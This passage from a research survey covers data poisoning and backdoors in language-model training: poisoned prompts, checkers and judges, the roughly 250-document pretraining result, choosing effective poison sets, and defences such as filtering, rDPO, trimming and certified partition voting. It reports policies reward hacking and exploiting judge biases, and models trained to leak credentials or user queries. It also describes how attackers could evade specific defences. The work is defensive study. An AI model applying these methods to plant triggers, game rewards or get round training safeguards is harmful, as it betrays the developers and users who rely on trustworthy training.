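Sanderson and colleagues are right that removing the labels takes away one way to poison the training, but Guo and colleagues are right about prompts, because somebody still has to write the problems, and many developers download them. Chen and colleagues had already poisoned RLHF through prompts alone, but they needed a reward model that mistakenly scored toxic answers highly, whereas here the reward is correct. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a parallel in classical reinforcement learning, where whoever supplies the simulator plants a backdoor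 without changing or even seeing the rewards.

### Wrong answer keys and weak tests

Someone who contributes problems may also contribute the answer keys or tests. How much damage a bad key does depends on whether its errors follow a pattern. Let a be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and b the chance that it rejects a right one. If the errors are random, right answers earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a, so the difference between them is

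J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7. Learning is slower, but it goes in the right direction as long as J is above zero. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. Other models are less robust, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

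An error that the policy can learn to trigger is far more dangerous than a random one. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. An attacker who can influence a checker would therefore do much more damage with one dependable loophole than with many random mistakes. Tests written in good faith already have loopholes. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. A malicious contributor could leave gaps like these on purpose.

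### Backdoors that a clean reward leaves in place

Training with a correct checker can also leave an earlier backdoor in place. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) took an agent whose SFT data contained 5% poison and trained it on 200 clean retail tasks with a reward for completing them. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in this training, so the reward could not discourage the planted behaviour.

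The attack by Lai and colleagues, in which a model learns to send questions to an attacker's server, can also plant new preferences during clean training. The researchers had the server add a recommendation for Bambu Lab 3D printers to its correct answers, with an instruction to copy it. The checker rewarded the correct answers, so training also reinforced the advertisement. By the end of training, Qwen3-8B mentioned the brand in 68% of its answers to new questions about printers, up from 7%, even without contacting the server. When the server supplied insecure code instead, the share of insecure code in the model's own answers rose from 6% to 72%.

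Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement but still learned to send questions to the server. That leak was hard to find with general safety tools. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled training answers, and none of the 13 involved the server. An AI auditor flagged 22 answers and was right about one. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably have caught the leak.

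### Training on other people's computers

GRPO is easy to spread over many computers because they only have to exchange written answers. In *Hail to the Thief*, by Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), each computer writes answers, shares them with the others, scores everything it receives and updates its own model. Sanderson and colleagues exclude this case from their claim because they assume a trusted central provider.

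Blagoev and colleagues used four computers, one of them malicious, to train Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters. The malicious computer submitted correct answers with something extra in them. The honest computers gave these answers full reward, and their models learned the extra material as well. The researchers then tested two defences:

| What the attacker added | Effect on the honest models | Likelihood check | AI judge |
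|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In nearly all answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| The claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% attack success | Failed | The claim spread until about round 50, then faded |
| An import of the attacker's code library | Over 50% attack success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long reasoning | Answers more than doubled in length | Failed | Failed |

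The likelihood check rejects an answer if any word or part of a word in it is not among the shared model's 50 most likely continuations. It takes little compute, but it requires every computer to run the same model. It missed the false equation, probably because "5" is a plausible enough continuation of "2 + 2 =". It also missed the long answers, which the attacker had taken from the model itself by sampling 80 answers per question and submitting the longest correct one.

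The judge was a separate 14-billion-parameter language model, and any answer it classified as malicious got no reward. It accepted fewer than 4% of answers with a false equation or an irrelevant phrase, but it also rejected 25% of honest, high-quality answers, whose training signal was lost. A version that judged answers without reasoning first accepted 95% of honest answers, but also 86% of answers with the irrelevant phrase. A larger, 32-billion-parameter version accepted 96% of honest answers and 37% of answers with the phrase.

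None of the attacks tried to get around the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that computers could check each other's work exactly if they ran identical models, shared their random seeds and used software that gives identical results on every machine. They did not build this check, which would expose answers that the attacker had edited but wouldn't help when the attacker chose which problems to poison.

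### Judges trained on poisoned data

Ordinary programs can't check whether an essay is good or medical advice is sensible, so developers often have a language model grade such answers. Many of these judge models learn from graded examples, which an attacker can poison.

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, trained a judge based on Mistral-7B to score answers from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10% of its training examples. They also trained the attacker's own model to put a trigger in every answer. The table shows the average scores that the judge gave to these answers when the trigger was a rare string of letters:

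| What the attacker could choose | Clean judge | Poisoned judge | Share of answers given a 5 by the poisoned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Inputs and labels | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
| Inputs, labels and which examples to poison | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

An attacker with full control raised the average score from 1.4 to 4.6 by poisoning only 1% of the examples. The weakest attacker achieved much less, because they could only publish good answers containing the trigger and hope that these ended up in the training data. When the trigger was a writing style, this attacker lowered the score from 1.55 to 1.24. An attacker who also controlled the labels raised the score from 2.38 to 4.62 with the same kind of trigger.

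Judges that screen for safety can be poisoned too. A poisoned version of a small Llama safety classifier let through 83% of unsafe prompts, though the clean version already let through 45%.

Tong and colleagues removed the backdoor by averaging the parameters of two judges, one trained to give scores and the other to pick the better of two answers. The average score fell from 4.90 back to 1.62, even though both judges had been trained on poisoned data. They did not test the defence against an attacker who had prepared for it.

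These experiments used the judge to evaluate finished models. If a developer used the judge as a source of reward, the policy would have to write the trigger itself before training could reinforce it. The policy would probably never write a trigger that was a rare string of letters, but it might write one that was a style of writing.

There is evidence that policies find such weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that deliberately gave AI judges eight biases. Policies trained against these judges learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. An unpoisoned judge can fail in the same way. One tended to approve anything that began like reasoning, and eventually 94% of the answers from the policy trained against it consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

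### What written principles change

Developers often give the judge written criteria, called a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this practice to Constitutional AI, a method that guides training with a fixed set of principles. Written principles help against some attacks on human feedback because a crowd of fake accounts can't change them by voting.

But the principles only partly determine the reward. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a verdict as a function of the answer, the instructions and criteria that the judge receives, and the judge's parameters. Better principles improve the criteria but don't change the parameters, so a backdoored judge can still give the attacker's answer full marks when it is given a good rubric. The rubric can even contain the trigger. When Tong and colleagues put it there,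 the judge gave the top score to 67.5% of the answers.

A judge with no backdoor still has biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models its score as

score = true quality + bias + random noise

If a judge adds half a point for a confident tone, even if the rubric doesn't mention tone, a confident answer that deserves 3.0 gets 3.5 and beats a cautious one that deserves 3.3. Training then makes the policy sound more confident instead of making its answers better.

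Rubrics also leave things out. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which the rubric checks only whether an answer names the right capital, so an answer with another factual error still gets full reward. Better judges don't fix this. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with medical rubrics in which a weak judge increasingly credited answers for criteria they hadn't met. These mistakes rose from 39% to 65% of newly credited criteria during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, but other judges comparing answers without the rubric still preferred the model from before training on 78% of prompts. The strong judge probably applied the rubric accurately, but the rubric left out much of what makes a medical answer good.

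## Whether more honest data dilutes the poison

Most poisoning experiments report the poison as a share of the data, such as 5% of comparisons or 0.1% of pretraining text. This suggests that an attacker must control a fixed share, so ten times as much honest data would mean the attacker needs ten times as much poisoned data. Larger language models would then be safer, because they train on more text. Suppose an attack needs 0.1% of the text, each poisoned document has about 1,700 tokens, and models train on 20 tokens per parameter (a common rule of thumb). The attacker would need about 7,000 documents to poison a model with 600 million parameters, and more than 150,000 for one with 13 billion.

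### About 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs hardly changes as the amount of clean data grows. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

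The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to the results implies that 100 times as much data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success only from about 30 to 34. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a prompt contained a trigger. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reach over 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

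In the pretraining result, the poisoned model only had to write gibberish. This is a very simple behaviour, since any gibberish counts, and it does little harm. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

More harmful behaviour seems to need more poison, at least if it has to survive later training. When Hu and colleagues put 2,500 poisoned documents into the pretraining text of a coding agent, the finished agent issued the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts containing a rare-string trigger. With about 500,000 documents, it did so on 20%. They kept the corpus size fixed, so the number and proportion of poisoned documents changed together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

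### When honest examples contradict the poison

Suppose an attacker adds 200 examples with a trigger that appears nowhere else. With 10,000 honest examples the poison rate is about 2%, and with 10 million it is 0.002%. In both cases the attacker supplies all the evidence about what should follow the trigger.

Now suppose the attacker uses those 200 examples to change a common judgement, one that comes up in 1% of honest examples. With 10,000 honest examples, only 100 contradict the poisoned ones, which outnumber them two to one. With 10 million, 100,000 contradict them, and the poison is only 0.2% of the evidence on that question. In this case the poison's share of the data matters again, so collecting more honest data helps.

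Honest data about the target of the attack therefore protects a developer, and the size of the whole dataset can be misleading. A million comparisons might include only 20 about a small company's product. Adding 30 false ones could then determine how the model talks about that product, although honest labels on similar products would slightly reduce the effect.

The way models are trained probably contributes too. Developers usually update a model on one small batch of data at a time. In a batch of 1,000 documents, a poisoned document has a thousandth of the influence on that update, whether training has a thousand updates or a hundred thousand. Extra honest data adds updates, but updates on text without the trigger do little to change the planted link. If updates are larger, the attacker should then need fewer examples. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate 16-fold, which makes updates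 larger, cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

Honest data can still weaken a backdoor if the model trains on it after the poison. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 later clean examples reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. Targeted examples worked much faster. For the backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought the success rate below 30%.

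In their Llama backdoor experiments, Souly and colleagues always used as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and increased only the amount of unrelated data. They did not test whether more refusals would have weakened the backdoor, so their result shows that unrelated data is a poor defence but not that all honest data is.

### Honest data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can even help the attacker by keeping a backdoor hidden. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to leak a user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples. Fewer than 750 never worked, even when they made up nearly half the data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 backdoored models also misbehaved on more than 2% of prompts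 without the trigger, compared with only 5 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that had no effect until it was mixed with honest data. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Training the original model on these lists alone never made it answer in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

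Their explanation is that the number task and the name always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name. A simple regression model captures this:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

L is how much of the trait appears when the trigger is present, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value of q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data on the same task. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76, while unrelated data leaves it at 0.03.

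The experiments broadly agree with the regression model. The language model stopped answering in German when general instructions replaced all the clean lists. It also stopped when the researchers removed the names from every example, even in set-ups where German answers had exceeded 90%. Without a name to set the poisoned examples apart, the clean ones contradicted them directly. But the regression model doesn't explain everything, since another language model learned the trait from enough poison without any clean data.

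Clarke and colleagues saw a smaller effect with reward hacking. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of gaming a task's evaluation criterion, all with a prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. With that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When ordinary answers under a normal prompt replaced 80% of the examples, the figure rose to 15.7%. A developer who tested the reward-hacking examples separately would have underestimated their effect in the full dataset.

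### Counts and rates in preference data

The preference experiments fit this explanation but test it weakly, because most changed the poison rate in a dataset of fixed size, which also changes the number of poisoned examples.

- The voting attack on Zephyr-7B is the best case for counts, since 100 false votes still had a strong effect among 10,000 honest votes on other subjects.
- The attack that hid harmful requests in 200 training problems used datasets too similar in size to separate count from rate.
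- PoisonBench's formula predicts success from the rate, but a formula based on the count would have fitted equally well.
- Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold has the same ambiguity, although the rate probably did matter, because ordinary harmful prompts trained the policy to refuse.
- RankPoison changed how long a chatbot's answers were in general, so honest labels contradicted it and the rate should matter, but the experiment used only one size of dataset.
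- The clearest support for rates is theoretical: Nika and colleagues' result that forcing a complete target policy on a learner takes poison in proportion to the honest data.

To settle whether more honest data dilutes the poison in learned rewards, researchers would have to repeat a preference attack with the same poison and very different amounts of honest data, some of it about the attacked question and some about other subjects.

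### Choosing which examples to poison

The number of examples an attacker needs also depends on which ones they use. Researchers usually choose them at random. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) kept the model, clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples fixed, and found that the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were chosen.

Their method starts with several hundred trial runs, each fine-tuning a model on a different small set of poisoned examples. A small language model learns from these runs to predict how well a set will work. It then scores hundreds of thousands of new sets, and the researchers test only the most promising ones. They estimate the computing cost at roughly $75 to $150.

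The table shows results for Llama-3-8B with 900 to 1,000 clean examples. It compares scoring whole sets with random choice and with a method that estimates the effect of each example separately:

| Behaviour on the trigger | Poisoned examples | Random choice (average) | Examples scored separately | Whole sets scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 9 | 20% | 48% | 80% |
| Outputs a file-deleting command | 9 | 29% | 43% | 69% |
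| Agrees to harmful requests | 5 | 34% | 56% | 58% |

For harmful requests, success meant only that the model said it would help, so the figures don't measure how harmful its full answers would have been.

Scoring whole sets works better because examples affect each other. In a smaller version of the refusal attack, researchers built sets step by step. The best one had no effect with two examples, but succeeded 33% of the time with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single example had no effect.

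An attacker may not know which model the victim will train. Muhamed and colleagues reused sets chosen for Llama-3-8B on nine other models. For two of the three behaviours, these sets beat the best of ten random sets on six models. For the third, the file-deleting command, they did so on only four.

Doubling the clean data while keeping the poison the same cut the attack's success rate to 0% under full-batch training, where every update averages over the whole dataset. With ordinary small batches, the rate still reached 71% in some runs. This fits the explanation about batches, because doubling the clean data roughly halves the poison's weight in a full-batch update but doesn't reduce the weight of a poisoned example within its small batch.

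Muhamed and colleagues did not test pretraining or RLHF. Their results still make any fixed number of poisoned examples, including 250, a poor safety limit, because randomly chosen examples may be far less effective than the best ones. A developer who tests a defence only against random poison could badly overestimate how well it works.

### Public poisoning campaigns

Getting the poison into the training data may be harder than producing it. Anthropic argues that access was already the attacker's main limit, since anyone sure of getting one page into the data could make that page longer. But anyone can edit parts of the web. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset.

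Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, openly tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect data that damages the companies' models. Futurism reports that the project's members work for major US AI companies, citing a source who spoke to The Register. In August, AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) described a Reddit group on data poisoning that had 46,000 followers. According to AdNews, misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

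That doesn't show that anyone poisoned a model's training. A search summary can repeat a false page it has just retrieved, with no change to the model. The same probably happened in a case quoted in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, despite the title. A writer published a made-up ranking of tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Ordinary retraining takes much longer, so the chatbots had most likely found the page through live search.

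None of these accounts shows that a campaign has changed the training of a deployed model. An outsider would struggle to prove that one had, because companies rarely publish their training data. The explanation above suggests that a campaign to make models worse at everything would be the easiest to dilute, because it has to compete with all the honest text on the same subjects. A campaign that planted a rare trigger, or a false claim about something nobody else writes about, would need far fewer pages.

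## Defences for preference data and reward models

Adding honest data doesn't reliably dilute poisoned data, so developers who train on other people's judgements need other defences. They can look for bad comparisons before training, use a training method that tolerates some of them, or test the finished model.

### Looking for bad comparisons

Filters built for image classifiers look for poisoned examples that stand out. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* tested several of them on preference data with 5% poison. In image networks, poisoned examples often separate from clean ones in the last layer, or form small groups of their own when a defender clusters examples by their gradients. Neither happened in the language models, where the few mostly poisoned clusters contained one to five examples. Removing the comparisons with the highest loss, on the theory that false labels contradict the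 rest of the data, also missed most of the poison.

When an attacker flipped the pairs that a clean DPO model ranked most confidently, removing the 10% of comparisons with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poison, perhaps because a trigger makes false labels easy to learn. The same filter missed poison that the attacker chose at random or by gradient. Even catching 60% is not enough, because the remaining poison would make up 2.2% of the remaining data, and Pathmanathan and colleagues planted this backdoor with 0.5%.

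A developer can also pay several people, say three, to label each pair and go with the majority. On a question that splits honest people 84 to 16, one dishonest rater among the three can get the less popular answer chosen 29% of the time, compared with 7% if all three are honest. On a question that splits them 60 to 40, the figures are 64% and 35%. Dropping raters who often disagree with the others also works less well on disputed questions. Neither check works on data with only one label per pair, such as the Anthropic comparisons that Rando and Tramèr poisoned.

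A clean reward model could replace the missing raters, but it would make many mistakes. Rando and Tramèr's clean 7B model agreed with the original annotators 73% of the time. If an attacker reversed the labels on a random 5% of the 42,500 pairs, a developer who deleted every pair where the model disagreed with the label would remove about 1,550 poisoned pairs and 10,900 honest ones. The remaining 570 or so poisoned pairs would make up 1.9% of the smaller dataset, more than the 0.5% that had been enough to damage the reward model.

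Deleting all the harmful prompts from safety data would remove the poisoned pairs meant to enable jailbreaks, but it would also remove the examples that train a chatbot to refuse. A filter that scans for dangerous content can't separate poisoned pairs from clean ones, because they differ only in the label and perhaps a trigger.

### Looking inside the reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, searched for suspect pairs using the reward model's internal activity. Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes this activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (64 out of 16,384 in this case). Many of the features respond to something recognisable, such as content that promotes discrimination. The method has four steps:

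1. Find the features whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected responses.
2. Have GPT-4o rate how closely each one relates to safety, and keep the ones with the top rating. This left 32.
3. Score each pair by how much safer its preferred response looks than its rejected one, judging only by those features.
4. Remove the pairs with the lowest scores.

The researchers tried this on about 102,000 comparisons with no added poison. Removing 4% of them this way raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's score on a safety test from 94.9 to 96.5, while removing 4% at random gave 94.3. Removing more did not raise the score further.

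The same scores also help an attacker. When Shi and colleagues flipped the labels of the highest-scoring 5% of pairs, the safety score fell to 75.1, compared with 93.9 after random flips. The model's score on ordinary chat did not fall, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed the drop in safety.

The filter would probably catch this attack, though Shi and colleagues did not test that. Swapping a pair's responses reverses the sign of its score, so the pairs with the highest scores become the ones with the lowest. An attacker who expected the filter could flip pairs with middling scores instead, or target something the 32 features don't measure, such as opinions about a product. The filter may also remove honest labels from people who preferred a helpful answer to a needless refusal, since refusals count as safe under some of the features.

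### A loss that allows for random flips

Instead of finding the false labels, a developer can change the training loss to allow for them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance reverses each label with a known probability ε, which is below one half. Their method, rDPO, replaces the DPO loss L with

[ (1 − ε) × L(label as given) − ε × L(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

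On average, the subtracted term cancels the effect of the flipped labels. Suppose ε is 0.3, and the model's loss on some pair is 0.2 with the true label and 1.71 with the false one. With ordinary DPO, the average loss would be 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.71 = 0.65. The corrected loss is −0.93 when the label is true and 2.84 when it is false, so its average is 0.7 × (−0.93) + 0.3 × 2.84 = 0.20, the same as the loss on clean data.

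The corrected loss varies much more from one label to the next, so training needs more data. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, reaching a given accuracy takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. This is about 6 times as many when 30% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, after randomly reversing 40% of the labels. On a scale where 1 is best, the reviews scored 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with rDPO, which matched DPO on clean labels. The correction also works for reward models, where it raised the score after PPO from 0.78 to 0.94. These comparisons were unusually clear, because the researchers had discarded pairs whose responses were about equally positive.

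### Why chosen flips are harder

Random flips pull every split towards 50–50 by a predictable amount, and rDPO undoes this by multiplying each split's distance from 50–50 by 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the assumed flip rate. With ε = 0.3, the multiplier is 2.5, so a 90–10 split that random flips have turned into 66–34 is restored to 90–10. But an attacker doesn't spread the flips evenly. If the attacker has turned a 60–40 split into 45–55, rDPO treats it as 37.5–62.5, and the attacker's lead grows from 10 points to 25.

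Yang and colleagues measured this on 160,000 comparisons from SHP, with 30% of the labels flipped in different ways. The targeted flips came from the greedy attack in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. The table shows how far each trained policy ended up from one that DPO had trained on clean labels, so lower is better:

| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Flips of the highest-impact pairs | Targeted flips |
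|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with a drift penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

rDPO was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones, even though the researchers had supplied the true flip rate. Fu and colleagues had also found that rDPO barely weakened their trigger attack.

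In the new defence, trimming, the developer estimates K, the largest number of labels an attacker could flip, and removes the K pairs whose flips could do the most damage. In a log-linear policy, these are the pairs whose responses differ most in their features, so the developer can find them without knowing which labels are false. Trimming worked very well against an attacker who had flipped exactly those pairs. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with many unflipped ones, and did worse than no defence.

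Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting policy made trimming much more resistant to targeted flips. WDPO, a method designed for data that doesn't match the model's later use, did slightly better. But even with no attack, WDPO was almost as far from the clean policy as it was under the targeted attack. I suspect such methods resist poison partly by learning less from all raters, including honest ones.

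This drawback matters because few attackers could flip 30% of the labels. In smaller tests on three datasets with 5% of labels flipped, every method with the drift penalty ended up further from the clean policy than undefended DPO did. On SHP, the distance was 0.030 with the penalty and 0.015 for undefended DPO.

Yang and colleagues also proved, for log-linear policies only, a limit on how far the policy can end up from the clean one after trimming. The limit holds for any set of up to K flips, even if the attacker knows the defence. The guarantee fails if K is too low, but setting it too high throws away good data. When the researchers set K to 48,000 on data with no flips, trimming moved the policy by 0.018.

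Evaluations of these methods can also give the defender an unrealistic advantage. *TPO* (2026) tests rDPO and two other methods on random flips and on flips chosen by margin, at rates from 10% to 40%, but it tunes each method on clean validation data. A developer with enough trusted preference data to do this could also use it to look for the attack.

Some reinforcement learning methods are designed to tolerate corrupted data. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset often estimates the long-run value of an action by regression, and a few false records can greatly skew an ordinary regression. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 method that makes the regression robust to such records. The method's guarantee is probabilistic and requires rewards and transitions to be linear in a set of features. The 2021 work also proved that, in this setting, agents are harder to protect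 when they learn from a fixed dataset than when they learn from live experience.

### Several reward models instead of one

A developer can train several reward models and distrust any score on which they disagree. This does little if the models all train on the same poisoned comparisons, because they will probably learn the same trigger and give similar scores when it appears. Training each model on a separate part of the data and combining their outputs by vote works better. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applied this method to language models and cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

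Splitting the data can help, possibly because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Each part contains about the same share of poison as the whole, but fewer poisoned examples. If an attacker adds 200 examples and the developer splits the data into 20 parts, each model is trained on only about ten of them, fewer than the 30 or so that Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attack needed.

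An attacker could respond by choosing better examples. Muhamed and colleagues reached an 80% success rate with nine well-chosen examples, so 99 might be enough to poison 11 of the 20 models, with nine for each. The attacker would have to control which part of the data each example went to, so the developer should keep the splitting method secret.

### Proving that a few examples can't change the answer

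Voting also allows certified robustness, a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change the result. Suppose a developer splits the comparisons into 101 parts and trains one reward model on each, and 70 models score response A higher while 31 score response B higher. Each example belongs to only one part, so a poisoned example can change at most one vote, and each changed vote reduces A's lead by two. After 19 changes, A still leads 51 to 50, but a 20th could make B win. In general, k poisoned examples cannot change the result if the lead is at least 2k + 1.

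The proof makes no assumptions about what the poisoned examples contain or how the models learn from them. The starting data doesn't need to be clean, because the proof only establishes how many further changes the result can withstand.

How the data is split matters when the attacker flips labels instead of adding pairs. Developers usually assign each pair to a part by a fixed calculation on its contents. If that calculation includes the label, a flip can move the pair to another part and affect two models, so a guarantee against 19 changes covers only nine flips. Developers can avoid this by leaving the label out of the calculation.

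The guarantees are small compared with known attacks. Even a unanimous vote of 101 models is guaranteed to withstand only 50 poisoned examples. To withstand the 212 that damaged Rando and Tramèr's reward model, a developer would need at least 425 models, all agreeing, each trained on only 100 of the 42,500 comparisons. Models trained on so little data would probably perform poorly and would often disagree.

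Partition voting gives the weakest guarantees on disputed questions. Suppose each of the 101 parts contains five labels on a question that divides honest raters 60 to 40, and each model follows the majority of its five. About 69 models would then choose the more popular answer, and that majority would hold against up to 18 poisoned examples. A simple count of all 505 labels would hold against up to 50 flipped labels. Partition voting is therefore most useful when a model generalises across many different comparisons and nobody can simply count the relevant labels.

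The proof covers only the data that the developer split. All 101 models usually start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could control every vote.

### Certificates for text and for agents

A chatbot's answer has many tokens, and most changes to it are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish between stability, where an attacker can't change the output at all, and validity, where the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often much easier to guarantee. If 101 models vote 50, 40 and 11 for three possible next words, five poisoned examples could be enough to change the winner. Making the third word win would take at least 23, because the attacker has to take votes from both of the others.

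With this method, Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's choice of software tools against attackers who change up to 0.5% of the dataset. For models that had undergone preference training, they certified stability for eight tokens, only a few words. Their certificates were much stronger for SFT than for DPO, which fits the evidence that DPO is easy to poison. Each answer is slow because every model in the vote must run. Training only part of each model speeds this up but weakens the guarantees.

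COPA applies partition voting to reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset. It splits the recorded episodes into parts, trains a policy on each, and has the policies vote on every action. It can certify that an attacker cannot change the action chosen in a given state, such as a car's decision to brake when its sensors detect a pedestrian. It can also compute a lower bound on the total reward by finding which actions an attacker could force in each state and following them to the worst outcome.

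Some states have a much narrower vote than others, and a single mistake there can do serious harm, as when the ball is about to reach the paddle in Pong. COPA therefore also counts the policies' votes from the last few states. Suppose the vote is 55 to 46 in the current state and was 80 to 21 in each of the three before it. The current vote alone survives four poisoned episodes. The four votes together total 295 to 109, a lead of 186. A poisoned policy can now change four votes, which reduces the lead by eight, so the result survives at least 23 poisoned episodes. This helps only when the right action rarely changes from one moment to the next. In tests on three environments, Wu and colleagues found that counting recent votes could improve the certificates significantly. One version of COPA chooses how many recent states to count at each step.

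The limit on total reward assumes that the reward is correct. That assumption holds for Pong, where the reward comes from the game's score. A chatbot trained with RLHF has no such score, and its reward is learned from the data under attack.

### Attackers who respond during training

Partition voting assumes that the attacker poisons a dataset before training. A developer who keeps updating a model on users' ratings also faces attackers who watch the model change and adjust their attacks. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a certificate for this case. The learner updates its parameters θ after each new example. Each example has a fixed probability ε of coming from an attacker who knows the whole history of training and can submit anything within set limits.

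The defender chooses a function λ that assigns a number to every possible θ, and looks for a constant c such that, for every θ and every permitted poisoned example,

(loss at θ) + (expected λ after the update) − λ(θ) ≤ c

Over a long period of training, the rises and falls in λ cancel out, so the average loss can't exceed c, no matter what the attacker does or when.

For example, suppose an estimate θ moves a fraction η of the way towards each new rating. Honest ratings average 0, the attacker's ratings are at most 1, and the loss is θ. If the defender chooses λ(θ) = θ/η, the left side simplifies to ε times the attacker's rating, so c is ε. An attacker who supplies 5% of the ratings (ε = 0.05) can't keep the estimate above 0.05 on average, however they time those ratings.

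Bose and colleagues search for the λ that gives the lowest limit, then choose training settings that balance this limit against performance on clean data. They tried this on HelpSteer, a public dataset of responses scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Their reward model was a weighted sum of features from BERT, an older language model. For both helpfulness and correctness, the certificates and the attacks they ran showed that badly chosen settings left the reward model vulnerable.

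This is direct evidence that a learned reward can have a certificate, but the reward was very simple. The model learned from scores for single responses instead of preference pairs, and Bose and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. The certificate also limits only the average loss, which is little protection once training pushes a policy toward the responses that the reward model overrates.

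### Checks on the finished model

A trusted test set is the easiest check to run, and Gmail's developers recommended one for spam filters. It can reveal that a reward model has become worse at judging ordinary safety questions. It won't reveal a backdoor unless some of the test prompts happen to contain the trigger, and disputed questions have no agreed answers to test against.

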